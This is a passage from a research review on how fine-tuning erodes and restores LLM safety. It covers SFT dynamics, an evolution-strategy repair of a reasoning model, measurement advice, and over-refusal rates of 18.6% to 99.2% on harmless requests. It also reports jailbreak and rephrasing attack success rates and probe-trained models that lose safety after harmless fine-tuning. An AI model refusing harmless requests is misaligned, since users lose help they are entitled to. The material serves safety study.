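Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of both the loss and the recovery of safety under SFT. Its simplest case has responses of one token. Let $s$ be the probability of a safe response, $a(y)$ the probability of response $y$ among the safe ones, and $b(y)$ its probability among the unsafe ones. If the training data contains $y$ with probability $p(y)$, one small update with learning rate $\eta$ changes $s$ by

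$$\Delta s = \eta\,s(1-s)\left[\sum_y p(y)\big(a(y)-b(y)\big) - s\sum_y a(y)^2 + (1-s)\sum_y b(y)^2\right]$$

The first sum, the "driving force", is positive when the data looks more like the model's safe responses than its unsafe ones. The other two terms form the "rebound force", which depends only on the model's current responses. A sum of squared probabilities is 1 if all the probability is on one response and 0.1 if it is spread evenly over ten.

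Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always in the same words, while its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If the data favours neither kind of response, the bracket equals −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If the refusals are also spread evenly over ten wordings, it equals −0.08. Refusal therefore becomes less likely about 11 times as fast when the model always uses the same wording. SFT raises the score of the example response and lowers the scores of the others in proportion to their current probability, so the score of a single very common response falls furthest.

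This differs from elasticity, which pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. In the simple formula above, nothing refers to the pretrained model.

#### Three predictions

The theory predicts that a strongly misaligned model is as easy to reverse as a strongly aligned one. Huang and colleagues trained base models in one direction and then the other. Safety fell quickly when they switched to unsafe responses, as did misalignment when they switched to good advice. Longer training in the first direction didn't prevent either reversal.

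Safety learned from narrow data should disappear faster. The team taught refusals with four datasets, ranging from one fixed sentence to responses rewritten in ten styles. Among models that started with the same safety rate, those trained on narrower datasets lost safety faster, even when the later data was Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. This suggests that developers could make refusals last longer with little effort by using more varied safety data.

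The most relevant prediction is the "rehearsal priming effect", in which a model relearns safety faster than it first learned it. Suppose two models both refuse 20% of the time, but only one has been trained on the safety data before, and that data contains a single stock refusal. The stock refusal makes up 80% of the previously trained model's refusals and 10% of the other model's. The sum of $p(y)a(y)$, which measures the overlap between the refusals in the data and the model's own, is therefore 0.8 for the previously trained model and 0.1 for the other, so the same data affects the previously trained model much more strongly.

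To test whether lost safety is gone or only hidden, Huang and colleagues trained models on safe responses for different lengths of time, then on unsafe responses until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its starting value. Finally, they retrained the models on the safe responses. Models with more safety training in the first stage recovered faster in the third. Similarly, models that harmless fine-tuning had apparently cured of misalignment became misaligned again within a few steps of bad training.

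They also found a trace before any retraining began. When Gemma 2 2B was back at its original safety rate, each token of the old safe responses was still about 40% more probable on average than in the starting model if the first stage had lasted 1,024 steps, and about 25% more probable if it had lasted 128. All three runs with different random seeds showed this.

So the earlier training left a trace, but that trace may be the style of Qwen3 8B, which wrote all the safe responses, rather than safety itself. In the theory, the trace lies in how the model divides its probability among safe responses, which does not affect how often it responds safely. Training a comparison group of models on harmless answers by Qwen3 8B in the first stage would show how much of the faster recovery comes from style.

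The theory covers only SFT with limited data and assumes that the way training on one prompt affects others stays fairly stable. The team didn't measure the two forces directly. Most of the experiments used a second stage that deliberately reversed the first, so they are weaker evidence about the recovery of refusals lost to mathematics training or DPO.

### Restoring safety to a reasoning model

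Latif and colleagues, who tested the Olmo 3 checkpoints, also tried to repair VibeThinker 3B with a three-part method called ESPG. VibeThinker 3B is a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 3B, and it gives unsafe responses more often than the original.

The first is an evolution strategy, which trains a model without gradients. At each step, it makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores their responses. It then moves the model's weights towards the changes that scored well. A judge model gave high scores for refusing harmful requests in both the reasoning and the final answer, and for helping with harmless ones.

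The second is an anchor on the weights themselves. Let $d_t$ be the total change in the weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ the direction suggested by the scores, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The next step gives

$$d_{t+1} = 0.995\,d_t + \eta\,g_t$$

The factor of 0.995 pulls the weights 0.5% of the way back towards the starting model at each step. Unlike a KL penalty, this pull doesn't depend on which prompts are in the run.

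Finally, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests during training. This made safe responses common enough to reward. The team removed the prompt for the final test, which used 200 new harmful requests with eight responses to each:

| Model | Unsafe responses | Unsafe final answers | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.5% | 12.3% | not given |
| VibeThinker 3B | 15.4% | 16.6% | 93.0% |
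| Evolution strategy, no anchor | 13.8% | 14.9% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 10.4% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 16.4% | 88.0% |

ESPG lowered the unsafe rate by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.6), enough to recover all the safety lost since Qwen2.5. The model solved one fewer of 200 reasoning problems after the repair. The improvement also held when requests were reworded. The most effective of 20 ways of rephrasing SORRY-Bench's requests got VibeThinker to comply 58.8% of the time before the repair and 23.4% after it.

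The anchor helped even though it pulled the weights towards a less safe model. It probably did so by limiting random drift, which is large when the method is noisy. An anchor can evidently help a model learn something the anchor model lacks.

Latif and colleagues showed that safety was recoverable, but not whether it had been hidden, because they didn't apply the same treatment to a model without earlier safety training. The training used only 30 different prompts, half of them harmful, but that doesn't show that the safety was there all along. By the step the team tested, the method had drawn and graded 45,000 responses, or 1,500 per prompt, which is enough to teach something new. The team suggests that the anchor may have preserved the model's internal refusal direction, but did not test this.

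The comparison with GRPO is also loose, since GRPO used 1,000 prompts and far fewer responses, but it does show how closely safe behaviour can depend on a prompt. GRPO reached the highest average reward during training, when the safety prompt was present, but produced no detectable improvement once the prompt was removed. The paper doesn't report testing VibeThinker with and without that prompt, which would have shown how much safety a prompt alone could restore.

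The team did only one training run per method and used the same judge model for the rewards and the final scores. They also did not measure whether ESPG refuses harmless requests more often.

### When a steady score hides change

The opposite mistake is to see a steady average and conclude that a later stage changed nothing. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, the study of two-stage DPO, provides an example. Besides its averages, it reports how the model's preference for the better response changed in each pair, measured per token so that long responses don't dominate. The table sorts the pairs by how strongly the model preferred the better response after the first stage. Positive numbers are gains on the first objective during the second stage:

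| First objective, then second | Weakest quarter | Second | Third | Strongest quarter | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 | 43.1% |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 | 71.8% |

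In the first row, most pairs got worse, but larger gains among the weakest pairs offset those losses, leaving an average gain of 0.004. In the second row, the losses on harmlessness were mostly on pairs where the preference was already weak. If refusals behave the same way, later training would do the most damage on borderline requests, and a test made of blatant requests would miss it.

Some of the change in the first row may be an artefact of sorting pairs by a score that is partly due to chance. The lowest-scoring pairs tend to rise at the next measurement and the highest to fall, even if nothing systematic has happened. Sorting by the original model's preferences would reduce the problem. The same artefact can't explain the last row, where the strongest pairs gained the most.

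The choice of measure matters too. On the margin for whole responses, coherence in that first run fell by 22%.

### What to measure after each stage

A developer who wants to know how each stage affected safety should run the same tests, with the same judge, on every checkpoint, because judges differ a great deal. On one shared set of responses, Latif and colleagues found that Claude Haiku marked about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. The judges usually ranked checkpoints in a similar order, but Haiku rated the Olmo 3 model trained by reinforcement learning on general prompts as less safe than the base model (67% unsafe versus 50%), while Opus rated it safer (21% versus 28%).

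The reference should also stay fixed, as in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, so that small losses add up to a visible one.

No single number covers safety. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trained models only on refusals and tested them in 30 combinations of model and type of harm. They refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. The Gemma 2 9B models that Nguyen and colleagues trained show the same problem in a milder form:

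| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% |

ORPO scores best in one column and SFT with reasoning scores best in the other. If a training stage moved a model from the last row to the one above it, the model would do much worse on a jailbreak test but better on a test of needless refusals.

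Safety evaluations should count unfinished answers separately. With one decoding setting, VibeThinker did not finish its reasoning on 36% of AILuminate's prompts. Counting those answers as safe would have lowered its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7%.

Developers should test with prompts that were not used in the new training stage, and with the system prompt that real users will have. A good score under the system prompt used in training may not carry over, as GRPO's result shows. Developers should also set aside some prompts that they never use to choose between methods. Latif and colleagues kept their 200 test requests out of training, but had already used them to check earlier experimental runs.

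A safety comparison based on a single test can be misleading. The same team tested the same saved models twice, with settings that should have made the output repeatable. In one test, the GRPO model was 3 points less safe than VibeThinker, and in the other it was 5.5 points safer. Tiny differences in computation had changed a word partway through a response, which changed the text that followed. Judging the same text again wouldn't have helped, since the judge nearly always gave the same verdict. Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces this noise. Reducing the variation between requests takes more prompts, and finding out whether a stage would have the same effect again takes more training runs.

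Even careful safety scores don't show how easily the next stage of training could undo a model's safety. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with models made safe by training against probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations. Two of the probe-trained models scored 0.09 and 0.08 on a harmfulness scale that goes up to 1, slightly better than the Llama model's 0.12. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised their scores to 0.83 and 0.91, while the Llama model's stayed at 0.12. Developers could test whether a checkpoint's safety is likely to last by running a short fine-tune like this on a copy, which takes little compute.
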